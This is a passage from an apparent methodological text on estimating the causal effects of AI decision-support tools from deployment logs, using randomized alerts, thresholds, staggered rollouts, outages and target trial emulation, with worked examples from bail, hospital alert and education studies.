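In the Coronary Drug Project, the method gives a much smaller estimate than the naive comparison. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of the men in each group took less than 80% of their pills. If we treat those men as having taken none, the estimated benefit of taking clofibrate is about 0.9 / 0.67, or 1.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The naive comparison, between good and poor adherers on clofibrate, gave 9.6 points.

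### Why alerts often break the conditions

Randomization makes the assignment unrelated to the confounders, but the method also requires the assignment to change the action often enough. If it does so in only 5% of cases, the calculation multiplies any chance error in the outcome difference by 20. The method also requires monotonicity, which means there are no *defiers*, people who take the action only when the output is hidden. Monotonicity could fail if a doctor distrusts the system so much that its advice deters them from a treatment they would otherwise have chosen.

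*Exclusion* is the condition that alerts violate most often. It requires the output to affect the outcome only through the recorded action. McLaughlin and Spiess note that exclusion fails when a recommendation changes how someone carries out a decision, or when a yes-or-no record leaves out aspects of the action, such as effort or timing. A sepsis alert might lead a nurse to check the patient more often even if the doctor decides against antibiotics. Partial adherence also violates exclusion, and it was the most common response to red alerts in the AI Consult trial.

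In the invented hospital, suppose extra checks lower the risk of every patient in the shown group by half a point. Only 1.5 of the two points then come from the precaution, so the true effect of following the recommendation is 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75 points instead of five. If the alert instead distracted staff from other problems, the estimate of five points would be too low. The effect of showing the output is two points in either case, which is one reason to report it first.

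Analysts can test the exclusion assumption, that showing the alert affects outcomes only through the recorded action, among patients whose action the alert could not have changed, such as those already receiving antibiotics. If showing the alert changes these patients' outcomes, it must work through another route. Finding no change is reassuring, but the alert might still affect other patients through such a route. Exclusion is seldom plausible for a chatbot, because its replies can affect the reader directly.

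### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A decision can also determine whether anyone sees the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court if released. In 2017, Lakkaraju and others called this the *selective labels problem*, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 800, of whom 80 (10%) miss their court date, and detains the 200 who seemed least reliable in person. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for all 1,000. If 40% of the detained would have missed court, the true figure is 16%. An analyst with only the log can tell that the true figure is between 8%, if all 200 would have appeared, and 28%, if none would have.

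It is hard to compare a model with a judge because, when the model recommends releasing someone the judge detained, there is no outcome to show which was right. Studies such as Kleinberg et al. (2018), on bail, partly address this problem by comparing judges who release different shares of similar defendants.

People who use AI systems face the same problem when they try to learn from experience. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor must act, for example by taking a biopsy, to find out whether a machine was right. In this model, even a rational doctor may never learn how good the machine is and may overrule it indefinitely.

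### Judge alone, score alone, and judge with score

The Dane County trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), used randomization to deal with selective labels. For every arrestee, court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Another formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return. The judge received a printout if the case number ended in an even digit. The trial's first year produced 1,891 cases.

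Imai and colleagues found little overall effect. The judge gave exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it. But the recommendations pushed in both directions, as counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues show:

| System's recommendation | Judge required cash, printout withheld | Judge required cash, printout provided |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
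| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

If an analyst used the printout as an instrument for cash bail across all cases, they would be dividing by an effect of less than half a percentage point, and the monotonicity assumption would fail. The two kinds of recommendation therefore need separate analyses.

Imai and colleagues also saw signs that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the system rated as risky. The judge gave signature bonds to 79% of women without the printout and 84% with it, but the data included only 400 women, so chance could explain the difference. To estimate effects for arrestees with different underlying risks, the researchers had to assume that their records captured what influenced both the judge's decision and the arrestee's behaviour. The judge also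 had a police affidavit and heard from lawyers, so the researchers tested how sensitive the results were to this assumption.

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume less. They require only that the printout was assigned at random, that every case could have fallen in either group, and that arrestees did not know whether the judge had a printout. This last condition, called single-blinding, serves as the exclusion restriction. They count a decision as wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends, or requires cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, though only the first kind of mistake can be observed.

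The trial can still show how the total error rate changed, even though the rate in each group is unknown. Because of randomization, about the same share of arrestees in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond. If the judge gave signature bonds to more of these people in one group, needless cash bail must have been lower in that group by the same amount. For new crimes, the visible mistakes (signature bonds followed by a new crime) fell from 211 of 943 cases without the printout to 202 of 948 with it, or by 1.07 percentage points. Arrestees who received signature bonds and committed no new crime rose from 494 to 503, or by 0.67 points, so needless cash bail fell by 0.67 points. The total error rate therefore fell by 1.74 points.

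That change could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the trial could have missed a useful improvement or a real deterioration.

The system alone never set an arrestee's bail, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still put bounds on how well it would have done. In the hearings without a printout, the judge and the system disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the system would have required cash, so the outcome was visible. Only the other 89 required best-case and worst-case assumptions. The system alone did significantly worse than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, with more needless cash bail. A language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse than the judge, but this is weak evidence about current models.

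These results come from one county, but they fit the wider literature. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviews the research and finds that AI has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### When overriding helps

People override AI systems for good reasons and bad ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of an Alibaba algorithm that recommended box sizes without accounting for foldable goods, so warehouse workers could pack some orders in smaller boxes than it suggested. Other workers chose larger boxes, possibly just to save effort. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.8%. But overrides raised profitability for newer products, where the tool had little sales history to learn from.

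An override reflects useful private information if the case would have gone worse had the person followed the advice. Researchers can't observe this directly in the log, but one way to test for it is to send a random selection of overrides for a second opinion. Some of those decisions will change, so the random selection can serve as an instrument for whether the advice was followed.

McLaughlin and Spiess could measure the value of overrides because they knew the right answer to every decision in their hiring experiment. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good, so overriding advice to reject an engineer was always correct. Unassisted participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time. An algorithm designed to make the best decisions on its own raised this to 76.2%, and one designed to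 focus on jobs other than engineering raised it to 81.6%.

Participants departed from the advice in 19.7% of decisions with the first algorithm and 25.6% with the second. The second algorithm was more helpful but had lower adherence, so a developer who tried to maximize adherence would have chosen the less helpful one. However, people don't always use their private information this well. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review in which people working with an algorithm outperformed both the people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of 53 articles.

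### Advice for people who will follow only some of it

The best advice depends on when people will follow it. In the hiring experiment, only about 40% of applicants with one personality type were good, so an algorithm deciding alone should reject them all. But unassisted participants already used what they knew about the jobs, and 57 of every 100 applicants of this type they hired were good. If participants always followed advice to reject this type, the advice would correct 43 mistakes and create 57 new ones for every 100 such hires. If they followed it for 80% of the bad hires and 20% of the good ones, it would correct 34 mistakes and create 11.

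McLaughlin and Spiess generally recommend finding out where reversing people's unassisted decisions would help, and giving no advice elsewhere. In this case, advising rejection helps if people are at least a third more likely to follow that advice when their own decision would have been wrong than when it would have been right.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study decisions that follow one another. They suppose that a person follows the algorithm's policy with probability θ and otherwise does what they did before:

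π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

If people follow a recommendation with the same probability θ in every case, the best action for a single decision is still the best advice. In a sequence of decisions, however, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from the recommendations can make the result arbitrarily worse than following either the recommended policy or the person's own policy throughout.

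Suppose a system recommends a lower drug dose followed by five daily blood tests. In this invented example, 2% of patients do badly if staff carry out every test, but 50% do badly if staff miss any. Under usual care, with the old dose and no tests, 10% do badly. If staff lower the dose but have a 90% chance of carrying out each test, they complete all five for only 59% of patients, and about 22% of patients do badly. A cautious plan that needs no tests, and under which 7% do badly, would be better advice unless staff carry out about 98% of tests.

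A developer can't rely on θ from last year's log, because people may respond differently to new advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest assigning several sets of recommendations at random and choosing, for each kind of case, the recommendation that led to the best average outcome. This method groups people by the recommendation they were assigned, whether or not they followed it, so it needs no separate estimate of adherence. But it assumes that people will react to a recommendation the same way when it becomes part of a new set.

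### What to record

Most of these analyses depend on information that ordinary logs leave out. For each case, an organization should record:

- The provisional decision, before the person sees the output. This separates advice that changed a decision from advice that merely matched it.
- The output itself, including when the system hides it, and whether the person saw it. A case with an unseen alert still belongs in its assigned group.
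- The action, with its time and any part of the advice the person left out.
- The reason for following or overriding, written before the outcome is known. Reasons may be rationalizations, but they can reveal a confounder that the log should include.

The provisional decision is especially valuable in a randomized trial. If people record it before the system randomly shows or hides the output, it cannot depend on the assignment. An analyst can then exclude the many cases where the provisional decision already matched the output and still fairly compare the group that saw the output with the group that didn't.

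Asking people for a provisional decision takes time and may change what they do next. Some may think harder, and others may defend what they have already written. An organization can measure these effects by asking for a provisional decision in a random share of cases.

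## Using thresholds, rollouts and accidents when outputs were not randomized

Most organizations introduce an AI system without randomizing who sees its outputs, but something close to chance may still have decided who saw them in some cases. A pulse reading may have pushed a patient's score over the alert threshold, one team may have received the software a month before another, or a server may have failed. Economists call these *natural experiments*. An analyst who uses one does not have to assume that the log records every confounder, but does have to make an assumption about the threshold, the timing or the accident.

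### Just above and just below an alert threshold

When an alert fires at a fixed score, a comparison of everyone who triggered it with everyone who didn't is mostly a comparison of sick patients with healthier ones. But if the cut-off is 65, a patient who scores 65.1 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64.9, and a slightly different pulse reading could have swapped them. *Regression discontinuity* uses only the cases near the cut-off. If S is the score, c the cut-off, and A = 1 when the score reaches c, the analyst fits a line on each side:

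Y = α + τA + β(S − c) + γA(S − c) + error, using only cases within a distance h of c

The effect is τ, the gap between the two lines at the cut-off, and h is called the bandwidth. In an invented example with a cut-off score of 65, 30% of patients with that score would have an emergency without an alert. The risk rises one percentage point with each point of the score, and the alert lowers it by eight percentage points. If scores are evenly spread, the average risk is 26.5% for patients up to seven points below the cut-off and 25.5% for those up to seven points above it. Comparing these averages makes the alert appear to lower risk by only one percentage point. The fitted lines reach the cut-off at 30% and 22%, which gives the correct effect of eight percentage points.

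The method assumes that, without the alert, risk would change smoothly across the threshold. This assumption fails if staff adjust scores to cross the threshold or if another rule takes effect at the same score. An analyst can look for a cluster of cases on one side of the threshold, for jumps in traits the alert could not change, such as age, and for a jump in outcomes at the same score when nobody received alerts. Lengerich and colleagues searched for unknown thresholds in pneumonia care, but here the analyst knows the threshold in advance.

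Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, applied the method at Stanford Hospital. The Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with a widely used hospital record system, combines 31 measurements into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor received an alert to meet and work through a checklist. The main outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a call to the rapid response team (staff who rush to patients whose condition is worsening), a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

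Among 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65, crossing the cut-off lowered the share of patients with an escalation by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Gallo and colleagues found no pile-up of scores at the cut-off and no jump there in age or earlier illness. They also looked at 1,731 patients whose scores the hospital had calculated but not shown to staff. In that group, escalations were 2.7 percentage points more common just above 65, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

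The result is still fragile. When Gallo and colleagues widened the bandwidth beyond nine points, the confidence interval included zero. Adding patients normally narrows an interval, so the estimate must have shrunk. The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from a 6.4-point reduction to a 5.6-point increase. Staff also decide whether to call the rapid response team, so if a nurse and doctor who had just met about a patient felt less need to call, escalations would fall even if the patient was no better off.

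The choice of score also matters because each patient had many. Gallo and colleagues used the highest one before any escalation. If an alert led to treatment that stopped a patient's score from climbing to 75, that patient would peak near 65 and make the group just above the cut-off look sicker than it should. Gallo and colleagues expected this to hide some of the benefit, but found little sign that it had happened.

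A regression discontinuity result applies only near the cut-off. The Stanford estimate is weak evidence about the effect on patients whose scores reached 90, whose doctors may recognize the danger without an alert, or on patients at 40, whose risk may already be low. A hospital deciding whether to start alerting at 50 needs other evidence. Gallo and colleagues suggest changing the threshold in steps and repeating the analysis each time.

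### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a prediction of whether each middle-school student would graduate from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 students whose outcomes were known. Fewer than 70% of the students labelled high-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk. This gap shows that the predictions were informative, but not whether the label helped or harmed anyone.

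The system turned a continuous score into three labels. It added and subtracted a margin of error, about 0.03 for most students, and compared the results with 0.785. A student whose predicted chance of graduating was below about 0.755 was therefore high-risk, and one above about 0.815 was low-risk. This gave Perdomo and colleagues two cut-offs to study:

| Change in label | Students near the cut-off | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
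|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The study covered 215,000 students, but fewer than 1% were close enough to the moderate-to-high cut-off to be included in the comparison. The resulting interval was so wide that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about ten points or more. Detecting a five-point effect with the same probability would have taken roughly four times as many students near the cut-off. The finding therefore doesn't establish whether the program was useful.

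It is also unclear what the label led schools to do, because nobody systematically recorded which kinds of help they gave, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The estimates therefore describe the effect of a label, much like an intention-to-treat effect, and not the effect of tutoring or counselling. The analysis covered only the districts that logged in to see the scores at least once a year, which were about two thirds of the total.

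Spillover is another problem. If a counsellor has time for a fixed number of students, giving one student a high-risk label may take help away from another just across the cut-off. The gap at the cut-off would then include one student's gain and the other's loss. In the extreme case, the label could raise one student's chance of graduating by 2.4 points and lower the other's by 2.4, producing the same 4.8-point gap with no increase in the expected number of graduates.

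Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students whom the first model ranked as least likely to graduate, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% ranked lowest by the second. They argue that helping either group would produce about the same number of extra graduates. This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which a comparison of students near one cut-off cannot establish.

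### Groups that got the tool at different times

An organization may give a tool to one group before another. *Difference-in-differences* compares how much each group changed:

effect = (Ȳ₁,after − Ȳ₁,before) − (Ȳ₀,after − Ȳ₀,before)

Here Ȳ is a group's average outcome. Group 1 received the tool and group 0 didn't. The first subtraction removes any lasting difference between the groups, such as sicker patients, and the second removes any change that affected both equally, such as a mild winter. This method relies less on chance than a threshold comparison does, because the groups can differ from the start. It assumes only that they would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is called *parallel trends*.

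In February 2021, a children's health system in Atlanta began showing some asthma specialists a score for each child's risk of an attack in the next 90 days. *Effectiveness of a Vendor Predictive Model for the Risk of Pediatric Asthma* (2023) compared visits to six doctors and other providers who volunteered to use the score against visits to their colleagues in the same departments.

| Within 90 days of a visit | Before | After | Change |
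|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay, volunteers | 1.41% | 0.65% | −0.76 points |
| Hospital stay, colleagues | 0.86% | 0.98% | +0.12 points |
| Emergency visit, volunteers | 5.78% | 5.45% | −0.33 points |
| Emergency visit, colleagues | 5.53% | 6.77% | +1.24 points |

After subtracting the colleagues' changes, the effect is a fall of about 0.9 points in hospital stays and 1.6 points in emergency visits. The adjusted fall in emergency visits is 1.44 points in the study's main text but 2.4 in its abstract, and the counts fit the smaller figure better.

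About four fifths of the apparent benefit for emergency visits comes from the increase among the colleagues' patients. That increase is evidence of a benefit only if the volunteers' patients would have had the same increase without the score. But the earlier period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when asthma attacks were less common than usual, and the return to normal may have affected the two groups differently. The share of patients with public insurance, which the study links to more emergency visits, also fell from 61.5% to 55.8% among the volunteers' patients, but only from 62.2% to 61.0% among their colleagues' patients. The study adjusted for insurance, but similar changes may have gone unrecorded.

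The result for hospital stays rests on 14 events after the score appeared, compared with about 30 expected at the old rate. The volunteers had started with an unusually high rate, which might have fallen anyway. The analysis accounted for repeated visits by the same patient, but apparently not for all the visits in the intervention group being to the same six providers. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

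Analysts usually test parallel trends by checking whether the groups moved together before the change. They can also rerun the analysis as if the tool had arrived a year earlier and see whether an "effect" appears. The asthma study relied on inspecting charts, where the trends looked roughly parallel. No test of the earlier period can show that the trends would have stayed parallel afterwards without the tool.

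### Staggered rollouts and the regression that can hide an effect

When a tool reaches many people on many dates, analysts often use a single regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βAᵢₜ + error

For worker i in month t, αᵢ accounts for the worker's lasting ability, δₜ accounts for anything that affected everyone that month, Aᵢₜ is 1 once the worker has the tool, and β is the tool's effect. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the staggered rollout of an assistant that suggested replies to customer-support agents during chats. Across 5,172 agents, access raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but slightly worse.

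New agents improve quickly with or without AI, so if managers gave them the tool first, the tool's estimated effect could include ordinary learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also adjusted for how long each agent had been in the job. Plotting performance by month before and after access provides another check, because agents who are about to get the tool shouldn't already be improving faster than the others.

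Even when trends are parallel, the regression can give a wrong estimate if the tool's effect grows over time. Suppose two equal-sized teams each resolve 20 issues a day without AI. The tool adds two issues a day in a team's first month of use and six a day in its second. One team gets the tool in month 2 and the other in month 3.

| Issues resolved per day | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
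| Early team | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| Late team | 20 | 20 | 22 |

The regression gives β = 0 even though the tool always helps, because it in effect averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, the early team gains two issues and the late team none, which correctly gives +2. Between months 2 and 3, the late team gains two while the early team, already using the tool, gains four. The regression uses the early team as the comparison group here, which gives −2. If the effect in the second month of use were eight instead of six, β would be −1, and the tool would appear to do harm.

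This problem is especially likely with AI tools because people learn how to use them, as the clinicians with AI Consult did in Kenya, and because developers keep improving them. The remedy is to compare each team only with people who do not yet have the tool. In the example, this comparison recovers the two-issue effect in the early team's first month but cannot measure the effect in the second, because by then both teams have the tool. Measuring long-term effects therefore requires some people to go without it for longer. Many of the agents in the customer-support data did not get access during the study, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results with methods designed to avoid the faulty comparison.

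### When everyone got it at once

If everyone receives a tool on the same day, the only comparison left may be with the past. An *interrupted time series* improves on a simple before-and-after comparison by taking the existing trend into account:

Yₜ = α + βt + γAₜ + δAₜ(t − T) + error

T is the date of the change, and Aₜ is 1 from then on. β is the trend before the change, γ is the sudden change at T, and δ is the change in trend afterwards. Suppose a hospital's death rate among high-risk patients falls by half a point every quarter for four years, from 24.5% to 17%, and the hospital introduces an AI system halfway through that has no effect. The average rate is 22.75% in the first two years and 18.75% in the next two. In a before-and-after comparison, the system appears to have cut the rate by four points, while the time-series model correctly estimates that γ and δ are zero.

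Comparing outcomes before and after a rollout or outage assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued and that nothing else changed at about the same time. Analysts can check whether a similar shift appears on dates when nothing happened, or in outcomes that the tool could not have affected. Neither check rules out a second change on the same date that affected the same outcome.

That problem affects a 2026 study in *NEJM AI* by Thomas Nahass and colleagues of the same deterioration score that Stanford used. At 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey, the highest-risk scores triggered messages directly to rapid response teams. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that, among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths fell from 23.1% before the system's introduction to 18.6% after. After adjustment for patients' risk,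 the odds of death were 18% lower. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, overstates the result by writing that the study "proved" the alerts drove this reduction.

The raw percentages amount to a 24% fall in the odds, so recorded differences between earlier and later patients account for about a quarter of the improvement. Unrecorded differences could account for more. The hospitals were also changing in several other ways:

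- They were still moving to a new record system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the pilot began in May 2023 and the alerts reached the whole system the following March, but the move to Epic's records was not due to finish until October 2024. If the new system captured vital signs more often, brief spikes could have put less sick patients in the high-risk group and lowered its death rate.
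- They had a wider campaign to reduce deaths. Cheney (2024), in *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%*, lists a sepsis alert, standard orders for treating sepsis, reviews of patients' deaths, and efforts to ensure enough intensive-care staff and beds.
- The campaign began as the hospitals were coming out of the pandemic, when leaders decided that death rates had room to improve. Rates that are unusually high when a campaign starts often fall without it.

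The figures on rapid response calls also suggest that the extra calls were not the whole cause. The share of high-risk hospital stays with a call rose by 12.2 percentage points, from 25.3% to 37.5%. An 18% reduction in the odds of death corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. If the extra calls alone had caused this, every 100 of them would have prevented about 27 deaths. But only 23 in 100 high-risk patients had been dying before, so the extra calls would have had to go to sicker patients than average and save a large share of those who would have died. For example, if those patients had a 50% risk of death, the calls would have had to prevent more than half of their deaths. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway. The researchers attribute the benefit to a combination of staff education, greater awareness and alerts.

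The two studies also treat calls to the rapid response team in opposite ways. At Stanford, a call counted as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent, whereas the RWJBarnabas alert was supposed to save lives by prompting more calls. A developer who combined the two logs and rewarded fewer calls would penalize the RWJBarnabas alert for prompting the calls it was designed to prompt.

The hospitals' staged rollout allows a stronger comparison than before-and-after averages, because one hospital started in May 2023 and three others started later that year. Comparing hospitals that had started with those still waiting would remove the effect of changes that affected the whole system at once. It still could not separate the effect of the alerts from that of the training each hospital received when its alerts began.

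### Outages and bans

An outage takes an AI system away from people who would otherwise have used it. If the failure has nothing to do with their work, it can serve as an instrument for use of the system. The analyst estimates

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βOᵢₜ + error

where Oᵢₜ is 1 if person i normally relies on the system and it is down at time t. β is the effect of losing access, and dividing it by the change in use gives the effect of use, as with a randomized output. People who never use the system provide a test, since their outcomes shouldn't change. Cheng, Lin and Zhao used ChatGPT outages in this way and found that stock trading fell when the chatbot was down, especially in companies with recent news.

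Outages are not always random. Servers are more likely to fail under heavy demand, which may come at the busiest time of day, and a failure at a cloud provider can take down other tools at the same time. Losing a tool for an hour also differs from never having had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that support agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during its outages, which is evidence that they had learned from it. Comparing those agents' work during outages with their work at other times would therefore miss part of the assistant's benefit. For people who have come to depend on a tool, the same comparison could exaggerate the benefit.

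Government bans last longer but usually happen in only one place. Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and access returned about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. But in their later analysis, of more than 36,000 users, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

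The two analyses differ, which shows the risk of relying on one country and a few days. People in Italy also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so the ban reduced ChatGPT use by less than it seemed to. Programmers may have produced less partly because they spent time restoring their access, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

### A faulty risk score

A software fault can change an output without changing the case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child-abuse hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report. For a time, a fault fed the model wrong values for some inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and studied the workers' decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

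With both scores, an analyst can hold the correct one fixed and vary the one that workers saw:

effect of the displayed score = E[D | shown high, correct low] − E[D | shown low, correct low]

D is 1 if the worker opens an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Workers must have been using information other than the displayed score, such as what the caller said or the family's records.

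The comparison assumes that the fault was unrelated to that other information. A fault in a particular input may mostly affect families with a particular kind of record, so an analyst should compare the affected and unaffected cases on everything the log contains. The finding also shows only that the workers caught some errors, not how many children were better off as a result.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

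Online stores often count a click on a recommendation as a success for the recommender. But someone looking at the first book in a series may already intend to buy the second and click its recommendation only because that is quicker than searching. *Estimating the causal impact of recommendation systems from observational data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) uses sudden surges in traffic to a product, such as those that might follow a mention on television, to separate clicks like these from clicks that the recommendation caused.

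Suppose, with invented numbers, that a book's page normally gets 1,000 visits a day and 100 clicks on a recommended sequel. After the author appears on television, it gets 5,000 visits and 200 clicks, while the number of people who reach the sequel by searching does not change. The extra visits show how often the recommendation causes a click:

causal click rate = change in recommendation clicks / change in visits = 100 / 4,000 = 2.5%

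On a normal day, the recommendation therefore causes about 25 of the 100 clicks, and the other 75 people would have found the sequel anyway.

The main assumption is that the surge does not increase demand for the recommended product. Steady direct traffic to that product, such as visits from searches, is evidence for this. The calculation also assumes that the extra visitors respond to recommendations as ordinary visitors do. If television viewers visit only out of curiosity and rarely click on anything, the estimated causal rate will be too low.

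Sharma and colleagues applied the method to nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million Amazon users, which included over 4,000 products with such surges. They estimated that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. Products with surges may not be typical, so the figure does not necessarily apply to the rest of Amazon or to other sites. But it shows how much counting clicks can overstate a recommender's effect.

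### Matching the design to the deployment

These designs depend on records that seem unimportant when a system goes live. An organization should log raw scores as well as alerts, every change to a threshold or model, the date each person got access, the reason people got access in that order, and the start and end of every outage. It should also keep calculating scores where nobody sees them yet, as Stanford did.

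| What happened in the deployment | Design | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|
| An alert fires at a fixed score | Regression discontinuity | Too few cases near the cut-off |
| One group got the tool and another didn't | Difference-in-differences | The groups were already changing differently |
| Teams got the tool on different dates | Comparison with teams still waiting | Earlier users serve as the comparison group |
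| Everyone got the tool on one date | Interrupted time series | Something else changed at the same time |
| The service went down or a government banned it | Instrument for use | The interruption affects outcomes by another route |
| A fault displayed wrong outputs | Comparison of cases with the same correct output | The fault affected a particular kind of case |
| Traffic to one item suddenly surged | Extra clicks per extra visit | The surge also raised demand for the recommended item |

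## Adjusting for recorded differences between cases

Some logs contain no random assignment and no useful threshold, staggered rollout or outage. The analyst then has to compare cases in which people acted differently, adjust for the recorded differences between them, and assume that the log contains every important confounder.

### Describing the trial that nobody ran

A good first step is *target trial emulation*. The analyst describes the randomized trial that would answer the question, then imitates each part of it as closely as the log allows. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts, including those already written down for the nurse's phone call, such as the population, the options and the outcome. The list also includes how people are assigned to each option and how to analyze the data.

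In a trial, a person qualifies, receives an assignment and enters follow-up at almost the same time. In a log, these events can be weeks apart, and choosing the wrong start date can make an effect appear where there is none.

Suppose 1,000 patients go home from hospital. Within two days, before any nurse has phoned, 100 of them return or die. Nurses then phone a random half of the other 900, but the call has no effect, and 10% of each half return or die over the next four weeks. An analyst who sorts all 1,000 patients by whether they received a call will find 45 bad outcomes among the 450 who did (10%) and 145 among the 550 who didn't (26%), so the call appears to prevent 16 bad outcomes per 100 patients.

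The error comes from assigning the first two days to the wrong group. Only people who got through those days without a bad outcome could receive a call, so all 100 early bad outcomes are counted in the group that was not phoned. This is another form of immortal time bias.

One remedy is to start follow-up at the end of the second day and include only the 900 patients still at home. Both groups then have a bad-outcome rate of 10%. Another is to start follow-up at discharge and enter a copy of every patient in both groups, because at discharge each patient's record fits either plan. The 100 early bad outcomes then count in both groups. After two days, the analyst drops each copy whose record no longer fits its group's plan and gives each remaining copy a weight of 2 to make up for the dropped ones. Both groups end up with 100 + 2 × 45 = 190 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. This method is called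 *clone-censor-weight*. If nurses don't choose whom to call at random, the weights have to reflect each patient's chance of receiving a call.

Errors like this are common in medicine. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned start times. They also describe studies of colon cancer that grouped patients by how much chemotherapy they had completed. Patients who died early could not complete a long course, so short courses appeared to more than triple the death rate (hazard ratio 3.33). Cloning and weighting reduced the ratio to 0.96, the same as in a randomized trial.

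Comparing an AI assistant's current users with non-users leaves out everyone who tried the assistant, did badly and gave up. An observational study of hormone therapy had this flaw and suggested that the therapy protected women from heart disease, but a later trial found that it raised the risk. When researchers reanalyzed the observational data by comparing women who were starting the therapy with women who weren't, they found an increase similar to the trial's.

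People who never start have no obvious start date. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* suggests matching each starter to an eligible person who has not started by that date, or treating each month as a new trial and pooling the results.

None of this removes confounding. Hansford and colleagues note that comparing two drugs with each other, instead of comparing one drug with no treatment, may reduce it, because people who need either drug tend to be more alike. For the same reason, comparing two versions of an alert may be less confounded than comparing cases with and without one.

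### Choosing the variables

In a causal diagram, confounding arises through paths that link the action to the outcome and begin with an arrow pointing into the action. Adjusting for severity, for example, blocks the path that runs through it. The analyst needs to block every such path without adjusting for anything that the action or output may have changed.

| Variable | Example | Adjust? |
|---|---|---|
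| Affects the action and the outcome | Severity on arrival | Yes |
| Affects only the outcome | An inherited risk the doctor doesn't know about | Optional, but makes the estimate more precise |
| Affects only the action | Which of two equally skilled doctors is on duty | Usually no |
| Changed by the output | The user's next message | No, when estimating the output's total effect |

Adjusting for something that affects only the action can increase bias. It removes unconfounded variation in the action, so any unrecorded confounding accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

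Adjusting for later messages can do more damage. Suppose a chatbot gives 2,000 users with a software problem either a brief or a detailed reply at random. Each group is half beginners and half experts, but the log doesn't record who is which. The detailed reply raises the share who solve the problem from 40% to 50% among beginners and from 80% to 90% among experts. After a brief reply, all the beginners and half the experts ask a follow-up question. After a detailed reply, half the beginners and none of the experts do. Asking doesn't affect whether they solve the problem.

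| Solved the problem | Brief reply | Detailed reply |
|---|---|---|
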